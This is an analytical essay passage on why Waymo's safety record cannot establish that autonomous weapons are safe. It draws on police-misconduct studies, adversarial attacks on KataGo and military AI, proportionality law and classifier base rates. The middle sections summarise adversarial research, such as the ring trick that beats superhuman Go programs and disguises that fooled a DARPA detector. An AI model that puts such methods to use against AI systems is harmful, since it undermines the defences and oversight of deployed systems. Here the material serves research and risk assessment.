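If an officer with no tickets had a 4% chance of being in a shooting incident, an odds ratio of 1.84 would mean an officer with tickets had about a 7% chance. Not every shooting is wrongful, and the study adjusted only for time on the job, so part of the difference could come from where officers worked. The difference is unlikely to be all chance, because Greene and colleagues found 90 significant results when they tested 77 items against seven outcomes, and chance alone would produce about 27.

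The files also recorded whether an applicant had ever been in a car accident. This is the closest item to Waymo's crash count, and it did not significantly predict any of the seven outcomes. It is a crude measure because it doesn't account for mileage or fault. Still, the driving items that did predict trouble were tickets and suspensions, which record rule-breaking. Scores on the academy's firearms exam didn't significantly predict any of the outcomes either.

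*Bad Cops* (Fyfe and Kane, 2005), a larger study of New York police, found a similar link before adjusting for other factors. It compared 1,543 officers whom the department forced out for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with their police academy classmates. Of those forced out, 17.9% had once had their driving licence suspended, against 11.8% of the classmates. After Fyfe and Kane adjusted for factors including arrests, previous jobs and the number of complaints against an officer, traffic violations no longer significantly predicted being forced out. But complaints could reflect the same recklessness as bad driving, so adjusting for them may have removed some of a real effect.

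The New York figures also show that a clean driving record barely lowers the estimated chance that a recruit will later be forced out for misconduct. About 2% of all officers lost their jobs for misconduct in those years. If the classmates were typical of all other officers, the chance was about 3% for recruits whose licence had been suspended and about 1.9% for those whose licence had not.

Misconduct in the same job is a much stronger predictor. Dilchert, Mercado and Ones (2026) followed 6,075 officers for five years. ScienceBlog's *The Officers Most Likely to Cause Problems Already Had a Record* reports that those with a confirmed history of unjustified force in an earlier police job were about ten times as likely to be sued for misconduct in the new one. But few recruits have such a history, and even good predictions miss most misconduct. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick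 and Ludwig, 2024) used complaints, use of force and other police records to estimate Chicago officers' risk. The riskiest 5% accounted for only about 22% of on-duty misconduct over the next two years.

Stoddard and colleagues also found that officers at high risk of misconduct on duty tended to be at high risk off duty, and suggest trauma and substance abuse as possible reasons. Alcohol may similarly link driving with violence. *Criminal charge history, handgun purchasing, and demographic characteristics of legal handgun purchasers* reports that, compared with gun buyers with no criminal history, those with a drink-driving conviction had 3.3 times the risk of a later violent crime charge. A sober driving record is therefore mild evidence of self-control in a person, but not in Waymo's software, which can't drink.

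### How consistent people are from one situation to the next

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one test was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between tests was about 0.23. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed the later research and concluded that correlations between a trait and behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceed about 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation between people.

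Defenders of character traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, and that averages are much more consistent. If any two tests have a correlation of r, the correlation between the average of k tests and the average of k other tests is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between single tests of honesty is 0.23, the average of ten tests would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of ten others. Both sides can therefore be right, since people may have fairly stable characters that are hard to see in any one situation.

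The improvement comes from sampling many different situations, so it helps the argument from driving less than it might seem to. Giving a child the same test ten times would mainly show how that child behaves in that test. Waymo's record covers a great variety of traffic, but every mile tests driving, so by this standard the record is a single, very precise test of general reliability.

Police departments seem to recognise that one kind of evidence is not enough. Applicants in Philadelphia also had to undergo a polygraph, a background investigation, and medical and psychological exams. The academy then taught recruits law, firearms and how to handle violent people, and tested them on each. A bad driving record could count against applicants, but they had to complete all of these steps even if their record was perfect.

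We also interpret a recruit's driving record using what we already know about people. An adult who can drive will almost certainly understand that a man with his hands up is surrendering, even though driving tests don't cover it. We can't assume the same of driving software. Waymo's cars, for instance, have sometimes failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signal.

### What would make the inference sound

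For a driving record to support trust in a weapon, researchers would have to identify a cause of safe behaviour that the two systems share. "Good engineering" would qualify only if they could measure it separately from the results it is supposed to explain. One possible measure is the share of serious faults that a developer finds before release. Researchers would then need failure rates for driving and for the use of force, in systems from many developers, to see whether systems with more of the supposed cause fail less often at both tasks. The most convincing evidence would come from changing the cause and watching both rates change, as the experiments on emergent misalignment did inside a language model.

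If the true correlation between failure rates in driving and in weapon use were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 independent systems for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 0.3, roughly the limit that Mischel described for people, they would need about 85. So far, Waymo is the only system that could be included for driving, and the study would also require trials of many weapons.

Even a strong correlation between safety in driving and safety in using weapons would only help to rank developers. The company with the safest cars would probably also make the safest weapon, but that weapon could still attack the wrong person once in every 50 engagements.

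## What an adversary does to a measured failure rate

Most situations a driverless car faces on the road arise without regard to its weaknesses. Someone who cuts in front of a Waymo taxi is usually trying to make a turn, not looking for the manoeuvre its software handles worst. An enemy in war has a strong reason to look for such weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. A failure rate measured in ordinary traffic can therefore be a poor guide to how the same system would perform against an enemy, even on the same street.

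### Average and worst-case failure rates

An average failure rate weights each situation by how often it arises. The worst-case rate is the failure rate in the situation the system handles worst, however rare. The mix of situations changes by accident when an army moves a weapon to a new town, but an *adaptive adversary*, an opponent who studies a system and changes their own behaviour to make it fail, changes the mix on purpose.

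Imagine two weapons that each make a wrongful attack in 1 encounter in 100,000. Weapon A has the same tiny chance of failing in every situation. Weapon B works perfectly in 99,999 of 100,000 equally common situations and always fails in the remaining one. Testers who draw situations at random would measure the same rate for both. But if an opponent learns to produce B's bad situation in a share *a* of encounters, then

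B's failure rate = a + (1 − a)/100,000

| How often the opponent produces the bad situation | B's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 encounter in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| 1 encounter in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 encounter in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Every encounter | 1 in 1 |

B's software is the same in every row. A's failure rate would stay at 1 in 100,000 whatever the opponent did. By the rule of three, 300,000 encounters without a failure would support a claim of 1 in 100,000 for either weapon, but an army could not tell from that record which of the two it had.

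An opponent who tried situations at random would need about 100,000 attempts to find the one that makes the system fail. With a copy of the software and a simulator that ran ten situations a second, the opponent could do this in less than three hours. Without a copy, the opponent would have to learn from encounters in the field, but could save time by building on near failures.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between A and B. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed some of the moves available to programs that play simplified poker. Random removal lowered one program's average result from −0.13 to −0.89. When an adversary chose which moves to remove, the result fell to −1.89, a drop 2.3 times as large. A RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found a sharper contrast with software that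 detects vehicles in radar images. Scattering certain objects at random in simulated scenes did not change the software's score of 57%, but placing the same objects deliberately cut it to 32%.

Ordinary results may not show which of two systems is harder to exploit. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), programs that were closely matched at a card game finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although the researchers ran that test only once for each program.

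### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played by the normal rules against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. They could query it about any position but not see its internal settings.

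The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version that chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that blocked the trick, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that used a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions before each move, but at that setting the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and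 often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

Both attackers play Go so badly that amateurs can beat them. KataGo's superiority over people in ordinary games didn't extend to positions that ordinary opponents never create.

A real enemy might not have a copy of the system to practise on, which would help the defender, but perhaps not much. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The trained attacker did far less well against programs it had never met, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people have since beaten both with the same trick.

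KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. At one setting, the attacker then won none of 50 games. After further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences against newly trained attackers:

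| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's win rate when the program searched 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions that show the trick | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computing power, and in the first two cases a longer search protected the program in many games. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

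But none of the defences stopped every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring trick. People have little trouble with these variations and can teach a novice to avoid them. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go because it should be unusually easy to defend, since it has few legal moves and the program is far better than its human opponents.

The same pattern has appeared in other software. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an attacker against a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut the attacker's success rate from 91% to 16%, but the attacker found a new weak point when it was trained again.

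### Countermeasures in war

Armies have long used camouflage, decoys and jamming against each other's weapons. Some figures from the war in Ukraine show how quickly such countermeasures can lower a weapon's success rate. Most of these figures are for weapons that fly to coordinates chosen by people, so they don't measure how well AI picks targets.

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes trials in early 2014 in which the shell was 97% reliable and had a median miss distance of 2 metres. The shell met its accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

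The share of Ukraine's Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10% within months, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments described in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The assessments attributed the fall to Russian jamming, but noted that gunners had fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts were not observed. In *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) told Congress of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the shell worked well until Russian forces adapted, and that Ukraine then stopped using it.

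Ukraine began using American guided bombs called JDAMs in February 2023, and their success rate dropped within weeks. In May the United States and the manufacturers supplied a version that resisted jamming better, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures and the hit rate reached a low in July. It was still above 60% for much of the year. A decline is not inevitable, since another bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. However, Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to lose their effect within a year.

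A miss is not the same as a wrongful engagement, although a shell that misses its target can still do harm where it lands. Evidence about software that recognises people is thinner. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a detection system by having Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded with simple disguises and odd ways of moving, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Paul Scharre, whose book tells the story, warns that the result does not show what AI could do by 2023. The eight attempts were also part of the same exercise, so they are far from eight independent trials.

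A success rate can fall for reasons other than an adaptive enemy. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles dropped from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, gives a longer record in which the rate rose and then fell, from 15% before the summer to 37% over the summer as a whole and 17% in most of October. The summer interceptions were also heavily clustered, with none in 36 of 50 attacks. RUSI considers it plausible that Russia changed the missiles' flight path or improved their decoys, but could not confirm either. PBS points to a simpler problem in 2026, a shortage of interceptors.

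### Pranks and vandalism against driverless cars

Driverless cars also face opponents, but much milder ones. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank in which 50 people ordered cars to one dead-end street at once. Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. In 2024, prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing the tyres of Waymo cars over three days (OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism*, 2024). During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned at least five of the cars, according to heise online's *Vandalism*, although Waymo thought the cars were burned only because they were nearby. Fortune (2025) reports that no riders or employees were harmed.

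A man in Denver comes closest to being an adaptive adversary. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe he has egged Waymo cars about 30 times since September 2026. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that he uses the same trick to stop the cars and has cost the company about $2,000. Thirty incidents are hardly noticeable in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, but the chance of getting stuck is presumably close to 1 for the cars he picks.

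Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone was trying to make a car hit a person. A taxi can usually respond safely by stopping, so most attempts to trick it only cause delays. Waymo's injury rate comes from streets where almost nobody wants the cars to injure people, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars would be if many people did.

### Why an adversary might matter less than this suggests

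Soldiers also fall for decoys and disguises. A fair test would compare a weapon with soldiers after opponents had adapted to both, and the soldiers' failure rate would rise too. Zhang and colleagues note that some ways of deceiving radar would fool human analysts as well as AI, so those methods are no reason to prefer people. Other tricks work only on software. In the RAND audio tests, an alteration too slight for people to notice cut a program's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 32%. The Go attackers beat KataGo but lost to amateur players. Because copies of a program make the same mistakes, a trick that fools one weapon would probably fool every other weapon running the same program.

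One advantage of software is that it can be corrected quickly. Zhang and colleagues retrained the radar model whose score had fallen to 32%, and it then scored 56%, almost as high as before the attack. They estimate that a force could develop a fix in days to weeks and install it in hours, while training personnel would take weeks. Patt reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%.

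But someone has to notice the problem first, and Zhang and colleagues say that how long this takes depends partly on luck. A force will soon notice if its shells stop hitting tanks, but it may not find out that a weapon has started attacking the wrong people. Suppose a force uses a weapon in 20 engagements a day, the enemy can cause a wrongful attack in a tenth of them, and noticing and fixing the weakness takes two weeks. The weapon would make about 28 wrongful attacks in that time.

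Some settings also give an opponent few options. Zhang and colleagues tested a technique for hiding a vehicle from cameras. When they applied it digitally, detection fell almost to zero, but in a field test it stopped working once the camera drone climbed above about 100 feet. They concluded that many such attacks are impractical in war, and that older methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that attacks from academic research may fail in real conditions, but that conventional cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical.

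This is good evidence against the idea that any enemy could easily blind military AI. However, the RAND study covered only ways to hide a target. It left for later work decoys that make a system detect a target that isn't there, which seem more likely to cause wrongful engagements. The point about limited options is most convincing for a narrow task such as shooting down missiles over open sea, which doesn't require lethal authority. Opponents of a drone that searches a town for fighters have far more options, and even the few legal moves in Go were enough for the attackers to succeed.

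### What red-team tests can show

Red-team testers play the enemy and try to make a system fail before a real enemy does. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to be tested against adaptive adversaries. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the US Air Force's tests include attacks on the AI itself. The report also warns that testing cannot cover every potential vulnerability.

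Ordinary use cannot replace such tests. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Training the first attacker took about 20 days on a single graphics processor.

A successful red-team attack shows that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that people with a certain level of skill, access and funding didn't find one. It doesn't give a failure rate per engagement. One useful measure is therefore the fewest resources with which an attack has succeeded. The second Go attacker needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute, roughly a hundred times as much as the first, which suggests that blocking the first attack had made KataGo considerably harder to beat.

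Testers can also apply the rule of three by counting attackers instead of engagements. If 60 independent red teams all failed, testers could be 95% confident that a similar team would have less than a 5% chance of success. The programme would be expensive, and the result would not cover an enemy state that had more time, better engineers or a captured weapon to study. Excalibur met its accuracy requirement under jamming in 2014, but those tests could include only the jamming that the testers had thought to use.

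### Why a good record can expire

A driverless taxi's safe miles are evidence about its future miles, as long as the software and the streets stay much the same. A weapon's past engagements are also evidence about future ones, but each engagement gives the enemy a chance to learn how the weapon behaves. The weapon's record may therefore improve while the weapon becomes easier to defeat.

Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 engagements without a wrongful attack, which is enough to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. The enemy then discovers how to cause a wrongful attack in 5% of engagements. After 100 more engagements, the weapon will have made about 5 wrongful attacks. The whole record now gives a rate of 1 in 620, although the current rate is 1 in 20. An army could give more weight to recent engagements, but it would then have fewer trials to estimate the rate from.

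An assessor could treat next month as a new setting and state how strongly they believe the weapon's failure rate will be no worse than before. If the enemy had captured one of the weapons, that belief would be weak, and the old record alone, however long, could not make the assessor confident in the weapon.

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine works at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. To support a claim of 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000 within that time, an army would need more than 200 engagements a day, none of them wrongful. By the time it had recorded enough engagements, the enemy might already have adapted.

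## What counts as a mistake in the use of force

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that somebody can tell which engagements were wrongful. A similar assumption is fair for crashes because Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault. Nobody has to decide whether the car drove well, so two people who apply the same rule to the same records should get about the same total.

Attacks in war are harder to count. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge that NATO described as part of a Serb supply route. A passenger train appeared less than a second before impact, and the bomb hit it. The bridge was still standing, so the airman controlling the weapon aimed a second bomb at the other end. The train had slid forward, and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died.

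A committee at the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, treated the bombing of the train as one of the five most problematic incidents of the campaign, but did not think any of them required investigation. Observers can agree that both bombs hit a train and still disagree about whether the second strike was a wrongful engagement.

### What an attacker has to estimate

The main rules are in *Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but countries generally accept some of its central rules as customary law. Three of these rules matter most here.

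*Distinction* means that attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a person's status can change within an hour. A building or bridge is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but the treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

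Under the rule of *proportionality*, an attacker must forecast both the harm to civilians and the "concrete and direct military advantage" of an attack, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes that this rule binds states in civil wars as well as international ones.

The forecast of harm can be crude. Just Security reports that the Israeli military estimated how many residents had left each neighbourhood by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels. If half had gone, it assumed that a building with ten prewar residents now held five, typically without watching the building to check. But families often leave together, so a house that was home to ten people may well contain either ten or none. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, notes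 that urban warfare has also raised important questions about which kinds of harm attackers must consider.

The comparison is harder still because lives and military advantage have no common unit. The ICTY committee gave two clear cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing near an ammunition dump should not rule out an air strike on it. For cases in between, the committee proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It accepted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same facts differently, and that commanders would not always agree.

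*Precaution* covers what the attacker does before and during the attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and warn them if circumstances permit. Planners must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They therefore have to estimate what a second look, a smaller weapon or an hour's delay would achieve.

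### When the same two deaths are lawful or unlawful

If an attacker expects to kill two bystanders, whether the attack is a mistake depends on what it would achieve and whether the attacker had a better option.

| Situation | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| A gun crew is about to shell a crowded town | Lawful, because the advantage is large |
| One soldier is guarding an empty warehouse | Unlawful, because two deaths are excessive for so small an advantage |
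| The gun crew can't fire for an hour, and the bystanders will leave in ten minutes | Unlawful, because the attacker could wait |
| The crew has left with its gun, and the attacker knows it | Unlawful, because nothing military remains to attack |

If a taxi killed two bystanders, that would be a fatal crash whatever the purpose of the trip. To judge whether an attack was a mistake, reviewers need to know what military advantage the attacker expected as well as how many people died. They could check a weapon's estimate of that advantage later only if the weapon had recorded it.

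The verdict depends on the attacker's expectations, so it can differ from what the outcome suggests. If the attacker in the first row had good reason to expect two deaths, but a family hiding in a cellar also died, the attack could still have been lawful. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators may consider only the information available at the time. Conversely, an attack that harms no civilians may have been unlawful if the attacker expected it to kill many.

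### How far experts disagree

*Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment showing how much judgments of proportionality vary from person to person. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read about two planned attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. The descriptions stated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so participants had to judge only proportionality.

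Participants first decided whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. For the headquarters, 91% of academics, 97% of officers and 74% of the public agreed that it was. Those who agreed could then answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, almost regardless of how many civilians died, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. This table covers the people who named a number.

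| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median limit | Airbase: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of these academics would accept at most 50 deaths for the headquarters, while another quarter would accept 500 or more. Statman and colleagues used a lenient test of agreement, which a group passed if the range of the middle half of its answers was no larger than the median. No expert group passed for either target, even when the researchers separated Americans from others. The middle half of American officers' limits for the headquarters spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for Israeli officers. Academics in different disciplines gave similar answers, and so did officers with and without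 combat experience.

The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an experiment on targeted killing with 331 legal experts, also found that judgements of proportionality responded to relevant facts. But the academics' limits also shifted if the question first mentioned an irrelevant figure of 30 deaths, although the officers' did not.

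Some of the disagreement may come from the descriptions. In a reply published with the experiment, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggested that participants had probably imagined different military advantages and also held different moral views. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters, so the exact ranges are uncertain. More detailed descriptions might bring the answers closer together, but they would not establish how many lives a given military advantage justifies. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

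### What a test score would measure

This disagreement limits the construct validity of any test of a weapon's judgement, because the score partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers. Testers might ask the software whether to attack a headquarters when 100 civilians would probably die. At least half of the academics in the table would allow the attack, and at least half of the officers would not. Software that answered yes would pass if a typical academic had written the answers and fail if a typical officer had.

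Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and two experts agree on 90 of them. Software that copied the first expert perfectly would score 100% on that expert's answers and 90% on the other's. The 10-point gap would reflect the experts' disagreement rather than the software's skill. Because that gap is a hundred times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would have to decide whose answers were right before they could use this test to establish a rate that low.

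Testers could use only cases on which experts agree. This would be a valid and useful test of whether a weapon avoids flagrant violations. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that experts agree when the expected harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, but think that most attacks fall between those extremes, where the test would give no information. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because experts can share a mistake.

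An army could instead set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. Testers could then measure precisely how often the weapon exceeded that limit. But they would be measuring only compliance with the army's policy. Someone who thought the limits were too high would not accept a perfect score as evidence that the weapon acted lawfully.

Amichai Cohen, another law professor who replied to the experiment, would focus on precautions. He argues that the vagueness of "excessive" is deliberate, and that civilians get most of their protection from attackers' duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. Reviewers could check many of these steps in a weapon's log, which would make testing easier, but a weapon could complete every step and still misidentify its target.

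Distinction is better suited to testing, because whether someone belongs to an armed group is usually a matter of fact. Some cases are debatable, such as whether a civilian who drives ammunition to the front is taking a direct part in the fighting, but a tester can keep those separate. A high score can still be misleading, even if every label is correct.

### Why half the people an accurate classifier flags can be civilians

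Consider software that classifies people as combatants or civilians and is right 99% of the time about each group. It observes 10,000 people in a town where 1 person in 100 is a combatant:

- Of the 100 combatants, it correctly flags 99.
- Of the 9,900 civilians, it wrongly flags 1%, which is also 99.

The weapon has flagged 198 people, half of them civilians. If it attacked everyone it flagged, it would kill as many civilians as combatants, even though its software was "99% accurate". There are so many more civilians than combatants that a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among combatants.

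In general, if a share p of the people are combatants and the software is right about each group with probability a, then

share of flags that are civilians = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

| Combatants among the people observed | Civilians among those flagged, at 99% accuracy | Civilians among those flagged, at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.9% |
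| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

Testers who use equal numbers of combatants and civilians would get the result in the first row and might conclude that only 1% of the weapon's attacks would be mistakes. In the town, 50% of the attacks would be mistakes with the same software. To reduce that to 1% without missing more combatants, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilians without a mistake to show that its error rate was no higher than this.

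A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Only 1 of the 99 wrongly flagged civilians would then be flagged again, along with 98 combatants. But a man carrying a rake may look like a man carrying a rifle in the second image too, especially to the same software. A useful second check would draw on different information, such as whether the man has just left a weapons store.

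The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. If they were right 97% of the time about each group and acted on a single glance, three-quarters of the people they flagged in this town would be civilians. The software would do better, but half of the people it flagged would still be civilians. In practice, soldiers may watch someone for longer or ask for more information, and a weapon could do the same. Under the rule on doubt, a flag that is as likely to be wrong as right should be a reason to keep looking, not to attack.

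### What nobody learns when a weapon holds fire

A self-driving taxi's cameras will usually show, a moment after it brakes for a shape in the road, whether the shape was a pedestrian or a plastic bag, but if an autonomous weapon doesn't attack someone, the person walks away and often nobody ever learns whether they were a combatant.

In the town, the software leaves 9,802 people unflagged, including one combatant. If investigators could identify everyone the weapon attacked, they would learn that half were civilians, but not how many combatants it had missed. Engineers who retrained the software on these results would have examples only of people the weapon had attacked, so they might never find out about a kind of combatant that the software always missed.

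Proportionality has the same problem. If a commander cancels a strike on a headquarters to spare civilians, nobody can observe how the battle would have gone with the strike. Waymo can use human drivers' records to estimate how many crashes its cars avoided, but an army doesn't have a large set of near-identical battles to compare.

Counting only wrongful engagements would also favour a weapon that rarely fires. A weapon that never attacked would have a perfect record, but it would have no military use, and soldiers might die in an ambush it could have stopped. A fair comparison therefore has to include combatants the weapon wrongly failed to attack, which are the errors least likely to be recorded.

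### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers kill civilians unlawfully for many reasons, including revenge, frustration, poor training and unclear orders. Arkin thinks people in combat face conditions no human was designed for, and that it is unrealistic to expect all of them to obey the law strictly.

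Arkin's most persuasive point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. An army could let a robot wait, even if that meant losing it. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to report violations by the soldiers they work with.

He adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Researchers think this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Software isn't subject to stress, but it can still misclassify an unfamiliar scene with high confidence.

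Several of these advantages don't require giving AI lethal authority. A remotely controlled robot can also wait without risking a soldier's life while a person decides whether it should fire. Arkin notes that abuses have still occurred with drones under direct human control. To justify removing the operator, one would need evidence that software makes fewer mistakes than a person who is already out of danger.

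Arkin's argument also applies better to distinction than to proportionality. The academics in Statman's experiment disagreed widely even though they were answering a questionnaire, not fighting for their lives. A machine's lack of fear and anger would not settle how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a headquarters.

Arkin was careful not to overclaim. He had tested only a prototype, in simulation, and he listed recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, among several profound technical challenges. He thought robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He included self-driving cars in a list of machines that people might once have called impossible but that now exist. Such examples are a reason not to rule out lawful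 robots in advance, but they aren't evidence that anyone has built one.

### A platoon leader's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published in October by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the kind of error that Arkin hopes machines would avoid. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

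Ramos nonetheless argues that a person should decide whether to kill, though he thinks AI could have helped that day by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to work out which. Software compares images with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to solve the problem. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to misidentify.

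His own story is weak evidence for that conclusion, since he exercised judgement with excellent support and was wrong. It is also weak evidence for replacing him, because all the information he had pointed the same way, and software with the same information might well have made the same mistake. A system that knew where every Ranger was could perhaps have prevented the mistake by warning him, and it wouldn't have needed lethal authority to do that.

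The difference between computing and judging doesn't determine which makes fewer mistakes. If software correctly recognised crouching children more often than soldiers did in realistic trials, that would be a good reason to trust it more with that part of the task. Ramos's argument is stronger for proportionality, where developers have no agreed set of right answers to train software on. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the related concern that protection for civilians will gradually weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. This danger also exists without autonomous weapons, because people already use rough statistics to estimate how many civilians are in a building. Even with a better estimate of how many would die, someone must still decide whether that number is excessive.

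Anyone who judges autonomous weapons by comparing their mistakes with soldiers' mistakes needs to know how often soldiers make them. Some people would object to autonomous killing even if the weapon never made a mistake, but that objection raises a separate moral question.

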